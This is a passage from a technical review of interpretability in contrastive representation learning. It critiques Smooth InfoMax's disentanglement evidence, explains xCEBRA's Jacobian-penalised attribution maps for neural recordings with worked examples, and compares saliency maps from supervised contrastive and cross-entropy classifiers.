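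The closest evidence for the first conjecture is a set of histograms of single dimensions. Smooth InfoMax's histograms followed a bell curve around zero, while some of Greedy InfoMax's were off-centre or had other shapes. But histograms of single dimensions cannot rule out gaps. Suppose one feature follows a bell curve around zero and a second randomly equals either the first or its negative. Both histograms are bell curves, yet every point lies on one of two diagonal lines and the rest of the plane is empty. A dimension that contained only noise would also produce a perfect bell curve.

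Denoodt and colleagues assume that Smooth InfoMax encourages disentanglement. They cite an argument that a standard normal prior does so in β-VAEs, and reason that it must do the same in Smooth InfoMax because the prior is the same. They consider the properties of β-VAEs well established and "do not aim to independently revalidate them". One of the papers they cite in support, by Locatello and colleagues, also proves that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions.

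### Does the penalty favour particular axes?

A standard normal distribution looks the same from every direction. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proved in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* that rotating the features and their noise together therefore doesn't change the β-VAE's loss. When they trained β-VAEs on images of simple shapes, raising β with this prior did not improve disentanglement. Priors that differed by direction did improve it, such as a normal distribution with a different width in each dimension.

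More recent Gaussian regularisers have the same limitation. LeJEPA, for instance, tests whether the features of the whole dataset follow a standard normal distribution. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shared Gaussianization* that an idealised version of LeJEPA's loss has the same best solutions as InfoNCE once the features are rescaled to length 1. In these solutions, positive pairs coincide and the features spread evenly over a sphere, and both properties still hold after any rotation of the features.

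The theorem of Mathieu and colleagues does not fully apply to Smooth InfoMax, because it allows the noise to rotate. In Smooth InfoMax, as in most β-VAEs, the noise is independent in each dimension, so the penalty depends somewhat on the choice of axes.

Suppose the matching task requires one direction of the feature space precisely, with noise of 0.1, and does not use a second direction. If the axes line up with these directions, the noise part of the penalty is 1.81 for the first axis and 0 for the second. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, both axes contribute equally to the direction that matters. The smallest penalty that keeps the required precision then comes from reducing the noise to 0.1 on both axes, which brings the noise part to 3.62. The part that depends on the means is unchanged, since rotation preserves length, so the total penalty is lower with the original axes.

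However, if the task requires equal precision in both directions, the penalty is 3.62 at every angle, so a network could mix the speaker's pitch with the vowel without increasing it.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show that independent noise and the reconstruction error together push an autoencoder's axes towards something like principal components. Burgess and colleagues similarly suggest that axes align with factors because different factors contribute different amounts to reconstruction. Smooth InfoMax has no reconstruction error during training, so neither explanation applies directly. The example above suggests that a related effect could occur with a contrastive loss, but it would sort directions by how precisely they must be encoded for the matching task. These directions need not correspond to vowels, consonants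 or speakers.

Even for β-VAEs, the evidence on β is mixed. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that a larger β makes the representation more conditionally independent but worsens reconstruction. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports several experiments in which higher values of β tended to encourage disentanglement, unlike in the experiments by Mathieu and colleagues.

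### What the penalty costs

Denoodt and colleagues used two datasets. One contains 851 artificial utterances, each lasting 640 milliseconds and made of alternating consonants and vowels, such as "gi-ga-bu". The other is the 100-hour subset of LibriSpeech that Löwe and colleagues had used. The network has three modules with 512 dimensions each, followed by a recurrent layer that combines information over time and has no noise or penalty. The table compares the accuracy of linear classifiers on the frozen features with that of fully supervised networks.

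| Task | Greedy InfoMax (%) | Smooth InfoMax (%) | Supervised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial speech, 3 vowels | 95.24 | 92.58 | 91.19 |
| Artificial speech, 9 syllables | 50.00 | 44.53 | 83.32 |
| LibriSpeech, 251 speakers | 98.60 | 96.02 | 98.90 |
| LibriSpeech, 41 speech sounds | 61.80 | 60.22 | 77.70 |

Denoodt and colleagues call this trade-off manageable, which seems fair for many uses. Speaker accuracy falls by only 2.6 percentage points, but the error rate nearly triples, from 1.4% to 4.0%. Accuracy falls most on syllables. Both contrastive methods already do poorly on them, probably because a consonant is too brief to help much in recognising later patches. When the researchers decoded the features of real utterances, the vowels were consistently correct, but the consonants were often unclear or wrong.

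The losses in accuracy are larger inside the network. With classifiers on the first module's output, speaker accuracy fell from 88.3% to 68.4%. This matters because every module was regularised to make the network easier to analyse at every depth.

The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of the penalty. Denoodt and colleagues do not report results for Smooth InfoMax with β set to 0, which would remove the penalty but keep the altered architecture and could still add noise.

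### The dimension-replacement test

The main interpretability experiment asks how many dimensions one must change to turn one recording into another. For each module, it has five steps:

1. Train a decoder to turn the module's features back into audio.
2. Choose a starting recording and a target recording, and compute the features of both.
3. Rank the 512 dimensions by how much they differ between the two recordings, on average over time.
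4. Replace the top N dimensions of the starting recording with the target's values.
5. Decode the mixture and measure how far it still is from the decoded target.

The remaining error is 100% if the replacement has no effect and 0% if the mixture matches the target. (The published formula divides by the distance between the mixture and the start, which would give enormous values when few dimensions change. The reported numbers make sense if the researchers divided by the distance between the start and the target.)

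These are the remaining errors with 64 of the 512 dimensions replaced.

| | Greedy InfoMax (%) | Smooth InfoMax (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial speech, module 1 | 82.4 | 18.0 |
| Artificial speech, module 2 | 77.8 | 21.0 |
| Artificial speech, module 3 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| LibriSpeech, module 1 | 58.0 | 10.6 |
| LibriSpeech, module 2 | 67.0 | 32.5 |
| LibriSpeech, module 3 | 65.7 | 52.0 |

If every dimension mattered equally, replacing an eighth of them would leave an error of roughly 87.5%. Greedy InfoMax comes close to that on artificial speech, so its information is spread across many dimensions. Smooth InfoMax concentrates its information much more, so an analyst who wants to know what distinguishes two recordings has fewer dimensions to examine.

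The benefit is much smaller in the third module on LibriSpeech, the most realistic case and the deepest regularised layer. With 64 dimensions replaced, more than half of the error remains. Even with 256 replaced, 23% remains, compared with 36% for Greedy InfoMax. The lower β on LibriSpeech may explain part of this, but it cannot explain all of it, because the first module had the same β and improved a great deal.

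Denoodt and colleagues found a similar pattern in the linear classifiers for vowels and speakers, where more dimensions had a weight near zero with Smooth InfoMax than with Greedy InfoMax. That evidence is weaker, because the size of a weight also depends on the scale of the feature. A feature with values ten times as large needs a weight a tenth the size. The penalty in Smooth InfoMax fixes the scale of the features, while Greedy InfoMax does not.

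### Fewer dimensions or separate factors?

Denoodt and colleagues treat the replacement test as a proxy for entanglement. They reason that artificial speech has only a few underlying factors, so if a network needs hundreds of dimensions to represent them, many of those dimensions must respond to the same factors. This is a reasonable argument that Greedy InfoMax's representations are redundant, but it doesn't show that the dimensions of Smooth InfoMax are disentangled.

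Imagine recordings that differ only in vowel and speaker, with two options for each, coded as 1 and −1. One network stores the vowel in its first dimension and the speaker in its second, and fills the other 510 with noise that the decoder ignores. Another network does the same but rotates those first two dimensions by 45 degrees, so that each mixes vowel and speaker. In both networks, replacing two dimensions turns any recording into any other, so both get a perfect score. When only one dimension is replaced, the rotated network can do better. The vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which differ in both vowel and speaker, become (1.41, 0) and (−1.41, 0) after a suitable rotation, so they differ in only one dimension.

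The penalty can produce this kind of concentration by switching dimensions off. Rolínek and colleagues describe how variational autoencoders typically fill some dimensions with pure noise and make the others precise, which they call the polarised regime. Demisse (2026) explains in *λ-VAE* that the penalty always pulls σ towards 1, and if a dimension contributes nothing to the main loss, nothing pulls it back. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) derives an exact cut-off for a linear autoencoder, where a direction survives only if its squared strength in the data exceeds β times the decoder's noise variance. Demisse treats the concentration of information as a defect and writes of "few overloaded dimensions", which is nearly the opposite of how Denoodt and colleagues interpret the same pattern.

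Some of the lost dimensions may have carried real factors. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, warn that strong regularisation can switch off true factors as well as noise. In *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, some β-VAEs trained on images of a coloured cube needed fewer dimensions because they ignored its rotation, and they reconstructed it as a cylinder of the right colour in the right place.

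The replacement test cannot detect this kind of loss because it compares the mixture with the decoded target, not with the original recording. If the features no longer contain the consonants, the decoder cannot reproduce them in either version, so their absence does not add to the error. On LibriSpeech, the modules where information became most concentrated also lost the most speaker accuracy.

| LibriSpeech | Reduction in remaining error, 64 dimensions (points) | Loss of speaker accuracy (points) |
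|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 47 | 19.9 |
| Module 2 | 35 | 6.1 |
| Module 3 | 14 | 4.2 |

Three modules are too few to establish a relationship, and the artificial data do not show the same pattern: the second module's remaining error fell by 57 points while its vowel accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.4%. Lost information is therefore unlikely to explain all of the concentration, although the network preserves vowels best.

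Concentration and disentanglement sometimes occur together. Burgess and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary variational autoencoder spread the two coordinates over four dimensions, while a β-VAE used two, one for each coordinate. But the β-VAE had a decoder and a reconstruction loss, and the researchers could check each dimension against the blob's known position.

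Denoodt and colleagues knew the syllables in their artificial utterances, so they could have made a similar check. They could have measured how much information each dimension carries about each vowel and consonant, or changed one dimension at a time and recorded which part of the utterance changed. They could also have reported the average σ of every dimension to show how many were switched off. Clapham and colleagues describe a dimension as active if its average σ is far below 1, passive if σ stays close to 1 and the mean close to 0, and mixed if it is active for only some inputs.

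No people took part in the evaluation either. An analyst is meant to vary a feature, listen to the decoded speech and work out what the feature represents. Denoodt and colleagues did not test whether listeners could do this, or whether they would find it easier with Smooth InfoMax than with Greedy InfoMax. As in the non-negative experiments, both networks are contrastive, so the comparison does not test the effect of the contrastive loss itself.

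## xCEBRA: a Jacobian penalty for attribution maps of neural recordings

Neuroscientists can record hundreds of neurons while an animal moves around, and they often want to know which neurons follow its position, its speed or neither. xCEBRA is a contrastive method that produces an attribution map linking each neuron to the factors that drive it. Non-negative features and Smooth InfoMax are meant to make single features readable. xCEBRA instead penalises how strongly the features change when the input changes, then uses those sensitivities to locate each factor in the recording. On synthetic data, the map distinguishes real connections from absent ones better than earlier attribution methods do. Without the penalty, it can miss real connections.

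### Which neuron follows which factor

Suppose a rat runs along a track. A few hidden quantities, called latent factors, describe its state at each moment, such as its position and speed. The recorded activity x depends on these factors z through an unknown function g, called the mixing function:

x = g(z)

The Jacobian of g, J_g, is a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each factor. Each entry is the rate at which the neuron's activity changes with that factor while the others stay fixed. A zero means the neuron does not depend on the factor at that moment. The scientific question is therefore which entries are zero.

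Correlating each neuron's activity with a rat's position does not show which neurons encode position. If the rat speeds up as it moves along a track, the activity of a neuron that encodes only speed will also correlate with position.

A small example with three neurons shows what a better method has to do:

- neuron 1 = position
- neuron 2 = speed
- neuron 3 = position + speed

The rows of J_g are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so neuron 1 has no connection to speed and neuron 2 has none to position. In a real experiment we would know neither g nor all the factors, so we would have to find the factors first.

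### Recovering factors up to a linear map

Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) tries to recover independent factors from a nonlinear mixture of them. This is impossible in general. Suppose two independent factors are normally distributed and their values, plotted against each other, form a round cloud of points. If we rotate each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, the new coordinates are also independent and normally distributed. We therefore can't tell from the data whether we have recovered the original factors or the rotated ones.

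*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes a way around this, which is to observe an additional variable and assume that the factors are independent given its value. For a recording, that variable can be time, and the factors are then assumed to be independent within each time slot (*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, 2022). The swirl leaves the overall cloud unchanged, but it usually alters how the cloud changes from one slot to the next.

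Contrastive learning is one way to use the additional variable. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) proposes training a classifier to distinguish real pairs of an observation and its additional variable from pairs with the additional variables shuffled. To do this well, the classifier has to learn how the observations depend on the variable.

InfoNCE can recover factors in a similar way, as Zimmermann and colleagues proved. Their argument has three steps:

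1. With unlimited negatives, the loss is lowest when the similarity of two feature vectors equals the logarithm of how much likelier they are as a positive pair than as a negative pair, apart from a term that depends only on the first of the two inputs.
2. Suppose positives become less likely as the distance between their factors grows, in exactly the way that the chosen similarity measure assumes. Distances between feature vectors must then match distances between factors, up to scale.
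3. A map that preserves all distances can only rotate, reflect and shift. It cannot bend or swirl.

With other distance measures, the map may also stretch and skew, but it remains linear apart from a shift. This is called identifiability up to a linear map. It is weaker than identifiability up to reordering and rescaling, which is the goal of using non-negative features, because a single feature may still be a mixture such as "position plus half of speed".

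### CEBRA

Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, applied this theory to neuroscience. Their method, CEBRA, uses InfoNCE to train a convolutional network on short windows of neural activity. The positive pairs come from the recording itself, so CEBRA needs no image-style distortions.

In the time-based mode, the positive for each reference moment is the moment a fixed interval later, and negatives are drawn at random from the whole recording. In the behaviour-based mode, CEBRA first collects the changes in position that occur over such an interval. For each reference moment, it draws one of these changes at random and adds it to the rat's position. The positive is the recorded moment when the rat was closest to the resulting position and running in the same direction, which may be minutes away from the reference moment.

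Schneider, Lee and Mathis trained CEBRA on recordings from the hippocampus of rats running on a 1.6-metre track, using position and direction as labels. A nearest-neighbour decoder could then locate the rat from the features with a median error of 5.8 cm, compared with 44.7 cm with shuffled labels. Shuffling also made the contrastive loss much higher. This is a helpful check because the user chooses the labels and could otherwise impose a structure that the neurons do not have.

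The two modes differ in which factors they recover, and this matters for attribution. The time-based mode recovers all the factors up to a linear map under the conditions of the theory, while the behaviour-based mode recovers only the factors that the labels describe.

Schneider, Lee and Mathis also distinguish recovery of the true factors from consistency, which means that two trained networks learn the same features up to a linear map. Consistency needs weaker assumptions and lets researchers compare features between runs or animals, but two networks can be consistent without either recovering the true factors.

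CEBRA does not indicate which neurons a factor drives. *BRAID* (2025), which describes a competing method, points out that CEBRA learns no model that predicts neural activity from its features. CEBRA therefore provides no estimate of g to differentiate, and any estimate of J_g has to come from the encoder, which maps in the opposite direction, from neural activity to features.

### What xCEBRA adds

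Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025), in *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, extend CEBRA in three ways.

1. They split the encoder's output into groups and give each group its own positive pairs. For example, one group could use pairs chosen by position, and another could use pairs chosen by time to cover factors without labels.
2. They penalise the encoder's Jacobian J_f, which has a row for each feature and a column for each neuron. The penalty is the sum of its squared entries, so it is large when small changes in neural activity cause large changes in the features.
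3. After training, they compute the pseudo-inverse of J_f and use it as the attribution map. They call this the inverted neuron gradient.

The training loss is

loss = sum of the groups' InfoNCE losses + λ × average squared size of J_f

λ should be as large as possible without making InfoNCE worse. Halving every feature would cut the penalty to a quarter, but it would also change the similarities and generally raise the contrastive loss. The penalty is meant to favour the smoothest of the encoders that do equally well on the contrastive task.

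The three-neuron example shows why there is a choice to make. Here are two encoders that both recover position and speed exactly.

| | Position estimate | Speed estimate | Squared size of J_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | neuron 1 | neuron 2 | 2 |
| Encoder B | ⅔ neuron 1 − ⅓ neuron 2 + ⅓ neuron 3 | −⅓ neuron 1 + ⅔ neuron 2 + ⅓ neuron 3 | 1.33 |

Encoders A and B produce identical features for every possible state of the rat, so no contrastive loss could distinguish them. Encoder A ignores neuron 3, whereas encoder B spreads its weight over all the neurons that carry relevant information. Encoder B has the smaller penalty, and no encoder that recovers both factors exactly has a smaller one.

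The next table compares the true connections with three attribution maps. Each cell gives the values for position and speed.

| | True J_g | Plain gradient of B | Pseudo-inverse for B | Pseudo-inverse for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | (0.67, −0.33) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.33, 0.67) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The plain gradient of encoder B links neuron 2 to position, although neuron 2 follows only speed. The link appears because neuron 3 contains both position and speed, and the encoder subtracts some of neuron 2 to remove the speed. The pseudo-inverse removes this false link, but it misses both connections of neuron 3 when applied to encoder A, so inversion without the penalty can also give a wrong map.

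Linear decoders of brain signals have long had the same problem. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that decoders often give weight to sources with no relevant signal, only to cancel noise they share with other sources. It multiplies the weights by the covariance of the recordings to find where the signal appears. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials*, which is about brain–computer interfaces, inverts the matrix of decoder weights instead. The inverted neuron gradient applies this inversion to a nonlinear encoder, separately at each moment.

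### Why the zeros survive

The theorem of Schneider and colleagues says that, under the assumptions of the theory, the pseudo-inverse has zeros wherever a neuron does not depend on any factor in a group. The proof starts from the result that contrastive training recovers the factors up to a linear map:

f(g(z)) = Bz + constant

If each group of features recovers only its own factors, the matrix B is block-diagonal, meaning that it mixes factors within a group but not between groups. Differentiating both sides gives

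J_f J_g = B

There are more neurons than factors, so this equation does not determine J_f. Its general solution is

J_f = B J_g⁺ + N, where N J_g = 0

Here J_g⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J_g. The matrix N describes how the encoder's output would change in response to patterns of activity that the factors never produce. In the example, neuron 3 always equals the sum of the other two, so its activity never falls while that of neurons 1 and 2 rises. Such a pattern would change the output of encoder A but not that of encoder B. InfoNCE is the same for both because the pattern never occurs in the data.

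The two parts of J_f are at right angles, so the penalty is the squared size of B J_g⁺ plus the squared size of N. Its minimum therefore has N = 0. What remains is J_f = B J_g⁺, and inverting it gives

J_f⁺ = J_g B⁻¹

If a neuron does not depend on any factor in the position group, its entries for that group in J_g are all zero. They remain zero after the multiplication because B⁻¹ is also block-diagonal. If the neuron depends on at least one of those factors, the group still has at least one non-zero entry after the multiplication, because B is invertible.

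The groups are essential because the penalty does not favour particular feature axes. Rotating the features changes neither the sum of squares in J_f nor the dot products. If the example had a single group and B rotated the two features by 45 degrees, neuron 1 would have values of about 0.71 in size for both features, instead of zero for one of them. The same can happen within a group, so if horizontal and vertical position share one, a neuron that follows only horizontal position may appear to follow both.

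A factor that leaks into another group can also make the map wrong. Suppose the second feature in the example were position plus speed instead of speed alone. The pseudo-inverse would then give neuron 2 the values (−1, 1), which falsely connects it to position, and neuron 3 the values (0, 1), which hides its real connection to position.

Using several kinds of positive pairs can separate factors that a single kind leaves mixed. Rusak and colleagues prove a related result for AnInfoNCE, their variant of InfoNCE: one encoder still recovers the factors when trained on several sets of pairs that vary them by different amounts. A suitable choice of sets can reduce the remaining ambiguity, even to the point where only the order of the factors is undetermined. They doubt that anyone could design such sets for photographs. Neuroscientists are better placed to do so because they can measure an animal's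 position or speed and choose pairs accordingly. The names of the factors also come from these measurements. A group trained only on time may capture a real factor, but researchers still have to identify it.

### Results on synthetic data

Schneider and colleagues tested the maps on synthetic data, where they knew every true connection. They scored each map by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real connection gets a larger attribution than a randomly chosen absent one. The score is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

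The method robustly separated zero from non-zero entries. It did significantly better than feature ablation, which removes an input and records how the output changes, and than Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over many combinations of other inputs. It also improved on other gradient-based methods.

Those methods may still explain the encoder well. In the example, encoder B uses neuron 2 to estimate position, so a plain gradient that gives neuron 2 some weight is faithful to what the network computes, and is wrong only about which neurons position drives. The inverted neuron gradient uses the encoder to draw a conclusion about the recording, which is what neuroscientists want and what the synthetic test scores methods on. The plain gradient is better for finding out how the encoder reaches its output.

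### Contrast or penalty?

xCEBRA uses the Jacobian penalty and the inversion as well as the contrastive loss, so the contrastive loss may not be the reason its maps are better than those of earlier attribution methods.

Even all three together do not guarantee a correct map. If every positive pair comes from labels, the encoder may leave out factors that the labels do not describe. Suppose the encoder in the example recovers only position. The smallest Jacobian that removes speed from the estimate is still (0.67, −0.33, 0.33). The pseudo-inverse of a single row is that row rescaled, which gives (1, −0.5, 0.5). Neuron 2 now seems connected to position as strongly as neuron 3. Inversion can remove this false connection only if the encoder also recovers speed, because otherwise it cannot separate out the activity that speed accounts for.

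The theorem does not cover encoders that omit factors. The time-based pairs help because they allow the encoder to learn factors that nobody measured, which the inversion can then take into account.

The last steps of the proof, however, start from the fact that the encoder recovers the factors up to a block-diagonal linear map, and do not depend on whether it learned to do so contrastively.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier trained with cross-entropy can also recover the true factors up to a linear map. The proof requires that the factors lie on a sphere, that each class scatters around its own centre, and that there are enough well-spread classes. The labels need not come from people; in one version, each training example and its distorted copies form their own class. The theorem does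 not divide the factors into groups, so getting the zeros that xCEBRA needs would take further work.

To test the contrastive loss directly, one would therefore use the same penalty to train a non-contrastive encoder that recovers the same groups of factors, then invert its Jacobian. If the resulting attribution map were as accurate as xCEBRA's, contrastive learning would be a convenient way to recover unlabelled factors from a recording, but not the source of the interpretability.

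### Real recordings and the missing ground truth

Schneider and colleagues also applied xCEBRA to real recordings of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal explores. They did not report an area under the ROC curve for these data. That score requires a list of which connections exist and which don't, and nobody has such a list for a living brain.

Neuroscientists do have prior knowledge about types of neuron. They can map where each neuron fires and calculate a grid score, which measures how closely the map resembles a hexagonal lattice. A neuron with a high score almost certainly encodes position, so a good attribution map should connect it to position. But this tests only for missed connections, because a neuron with a low score may still encode position in another way, for example by firing in a single place or along a wall. Grid scores therefore provide hardly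 any examples of absent connections, which are the subject of the theorem.

The grid score is not independent evidence either, since researchers calculate it from the same activity used to train the encoder. If the animal tends to run fast in certain places, a speed neuron's map will have spatial structure.

An experiment that changes one factor while holding the others fixed would be more convincing. Researchers might do this in virtual reality, for instance by changing how far the scenery moves with each step, so that the animal's apparent position no longer depends on its running speed in the usual way. A neuron that xCEBRA connects only to speed should not respond to this change. Silencing a neuron would test whether the brain needs it to find its way, rather than whether position drives it.

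CEBRA's decoding results on rats show that its features contain information about the animals' position. These results do not fill this gap, because position would be equally decodable from encoders A and B, which give different attribution maps.

Schneider and colleagues hope that their method will also help to explain how artificial networks make decisions. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) already applies CEBRA to language models. It fits a model that switches between a small number of regimes to the resulting trajectories, and derives a condition under which CEBRA should separate the regimes better than principal components do. Models trained for reasoning met this condition substantially more often than base models did. The study uses CEBRA's features, not xCEBRA's attribution maps. Artificial networks would be a good place to test such maps, because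 researchers can change the networks' internal activity at will.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem applies to an encoder that exactly minimises the loss with unlimited data. Real training stops before reaching that minimum and uses a finite recording, so the entries that should be zero are only small, and separating them from the rest requires a threshold. The area under the ROC curve depends only on how the entries are ranked, so it can be computed without choosing one. But a neuroscientist could not use even a perfect ranking on synthetic data to set the threshold for a new recording.

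The mixing function must also be injective, which means that two different states of the animal never produce the same activity. This can fail with grid cells that share the same spacing and orientation, because their joint pattern repeats at regular intervals and so cannot distinguish two places that are one interval apart. Recording cells with several spacings would help. A factor that affects none of the recorded neurons cannot be recovered.

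The recovery theorems for CEBRA also assume that the factors are spread evenly over their range and that they change over time in a way that matches the similarity measure. Animal behaviour rarely meets these assumptions. A rat may rest at the ends of a track and run through the middle, so some combinations of position and speed hardly ever occur. This is the same kind of dependence that makes simple correlations misleading, and the theory does not guarantee that xCEBRA can handle it. Factors may also vary at different rates. Position changes little in a tenth of a second, while speed can change a lot, and Rusak and colleagues showed in experiments on artificial data that ordinary InfoNCE can lose the more variable factors.

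Noise is another difficulty, because real neurons do not follow x = g(z) exactly. Suppose neuron 3 in the example is very noisy. Encoder A, which ignores it, would then estimate position and speed more accurately than encoder B and have a lower contrastive loss. The rule for choosing λ does not allow the penalty to make InfoNCE worse, so training would favour something close to encoder A, and the map would largely miss neuron 3's connections. The method may therefore overlook neurons that respond to a factor, but unreliably.

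Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only whether a connection exists. The map equals J_g multiplied by B⁻¹, and B is unknown. If the encoder doubles position and halves speed, neuron 3 gets 0.5 for position and 2 for speed, although it depends equally on both. When a group has one factor, comparing neurons within its column is safer than comparing one neuron's values across factors, since B rescales the whole column by the same amount. In larger groups, B can also mix the factors, which changes the relative sizes of the neurons' values.

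Finally, the Jacobian describes a single moment. A neuron that fires most strongly in the middle of the track follows position, but its derivative is zero at its peak, where a small step in either direction hardly changes its activity, and at the far ends, where it is silent. Concluding that a neuron is unrelated to a factor therefore requires values near zero throughout the recording, including in states where the neuron would be expected to respond.

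## Saliency maps from supervised contrastive and cross-entropy classifiers

xCEBRA's maps depend on a penalty as well as a contrastive loss. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used no penalty. They trained the same image networks either with cross-entropy or with a contrastive loss that uses class labels, and compared the saliency maps. Maps from the supervised contrastive loss scored better for faithfulness, stability and compactness, but differed less from one class to another. However, the training recipes also differed, and the faithfulness score depends on the network as well as on the map.

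### Explaining an encoder that has no classes

A saliency map explains a single number, and a classifier outputs one for each class, such as its score for "dog". A contrastive encoder outputs only a list of features without known meanings, so we first have to choose what the map should explain.

The simplest choice is to train a linear probe on the encoder and explain the probe's class scores. Arrighi and colleagues did this, so their contrastive networks produced the same kind of output as ordinary classifiers. The resulting map describes the encoder and the probe together.

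One can also explain why an encoder represents two images alike by covering parts of them and recording how far the similarity falls. If both photographs show the same dog on the same lawn, covering its face in only one may hardly matter, because the rest still matches. Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022), in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, therefore cover random regions of both images at once, using 100 masks that each hide 10% to 30% of an image. They add that an explanation computed before the projector leaves out much of what the network has learned to ignore, such as changes in colour.

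A third option is to explain an image's similarity to a chosen set of reference images. Earlier methods such as RELAX looked for the pixels whose removal moves an image's features away from their original position, but a move in an arbitrary direction may not mean anything to a person. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, explain this number instead:

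average similarity to the reference images − average similarity to a comparison set

Suppose a dog photograph has an average similarity of 0.8 to other dogs and 0.5 to random images, a difference of 0.3. If hiding the sky lowers both similarities by 0.1, the difference stays at 0.3 and the sky is scored as unimportant. If hiding the dog's face lowers them to 0.5 and 0.4, the difference falls to 0.1, so the face is scored as important.

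To test this, Lin and colleagues started with a blurred image, restored the most important pixels first, and tracked the probability that a linear classifier gave to the reference class. With one common attribution method, the average probability for SimCLR on ImageNet was 0.42 with the new target and 0.36 when they explained the image's similarity to itself. For a network trained on X-rays, the figures were 0.81 and 0.63. On CIFAR-10 the new target did slightly worse, at 0.39 against 0.40. Because the contrast is in the explanation target rather than the training, the method also works for ordinary classifiers, including the X-ray network.

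### Two contrastive losses that use labels

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, extended InfoNCE to many positives with the same label. For each image, their supervised contrastive loss is

loss = average over positives of −log ( exp(s₊/τ) / sum over all other images of exp(s/τ) )

where s₊ is the similarity to one positive and s is the similarity to each other image in the batch. Suppose the batch for a dog photograph contains two more dogs with similarity 1 and a car with similarity 0. At temperature 1, each dog gets a probability of e/(2e + 1) ≈ 0.42, so the loss is 0.86. It could never fall below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in this batch, because the two positives have to share the probability.

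Khosla and colleagues reached 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet with the formula above, which averages outside the logarithm, and 67.4% when they averaged inside it.

The triplet loss is older and compares only three images at a time. *FaceNet* (2015) used it to recognise faces:

loss = max(0, d₊² − d₋² + α)

Here d₊ is the distance from an image to one of the same class, d₋ is its distance to one of a different class, and α is a margin, which Arrighi and colleagues set to 0.3. If two dog images have the vector (1, 0) and a car image has (0, 1), then d₊² is 0 and d₋² is 2. The loss is zero, so the network learns nothing from this triplet. Training therefore depends on finding harder triplets. Arrighi and colleagues looked for semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the image than the positive is, but by less than the margin.

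### Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM

The last convolutional layer of an image network consists of channels. Each channel is a coarse grid that records where in the image one feature is active. Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turns these grids into a map for a chosen class in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in every channel.
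2. Average the gradient over each channel, which gives one weight per channel.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the results, replace negative values with zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

A ResNet averages each channel over the image and feeds the averages to a linear classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues show that in such a network, the Grad-CAM weights for a class are the classifier's weights for that class, apart from a constant factor. The map therefore stays the same if we rotate the channels and adjust the classifier to compensate.

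The dependence on the classifier creates a different ambiguity. Suppose one channel responds to dogs' faces and another to grass, and the classifier's weights for these channels are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "car". If we add 1 to both classes' grass weights, the two scores for any given image rise by the same amount. The probabilities and the cross-entropy loss stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. But the dog map now highlights grass as well as faces.

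In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two classifiers that made identical predictions from the same frozen encoder. They applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network to the pixels. They arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the image of the right class. One classifier scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

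*Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) produces a saliency map without using the classifier. The map is the first principal component of the channels, which is the spatial pattern that accounts for most of their activity. The method works for any convolutional encoder and is good at finding objects. With the VGG-16 network, its localisation error rate was 47.7%, compared with 56.5% for Grad-CAM.

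But Eigen-CAM gives the same map for every class, and *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that the map does not reflect contributions to the class prediction. When Bany Muhammad and Yeasin added adversarial noise that changed the network's prediction, the map barely changed. They present this as robustness, but it means the map does not explain the prediction.

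### Five qualities of a saliency map

Arrighi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, a 50-class subset of ImageNet in which the outline of each object is marked. They trained each network five times from different random seeds with each of three losses: cross-entropy, supervised contrastive and triplet. No heatmap plays any part in the training, unlike in methods that train on the explanations themselves. They then scored the maps on five qualities:

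- **Faithfulness** is agreement with what the network computes. Pixel-flipping removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the network's output for the predicted class. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A good map finds the pixels that matter first, so the output falls quickly and the area is small.
- **Continuity** is stability under small changes to the image. The score is the structural similarity of the maps before and after adding faint noise, where 1 means that the maps are identical.
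- **Contrastivity** is the difference between maps for different classes. The score is the structural similarity of the map for the predicted class and the map for another class chosen at random, so lower is better.
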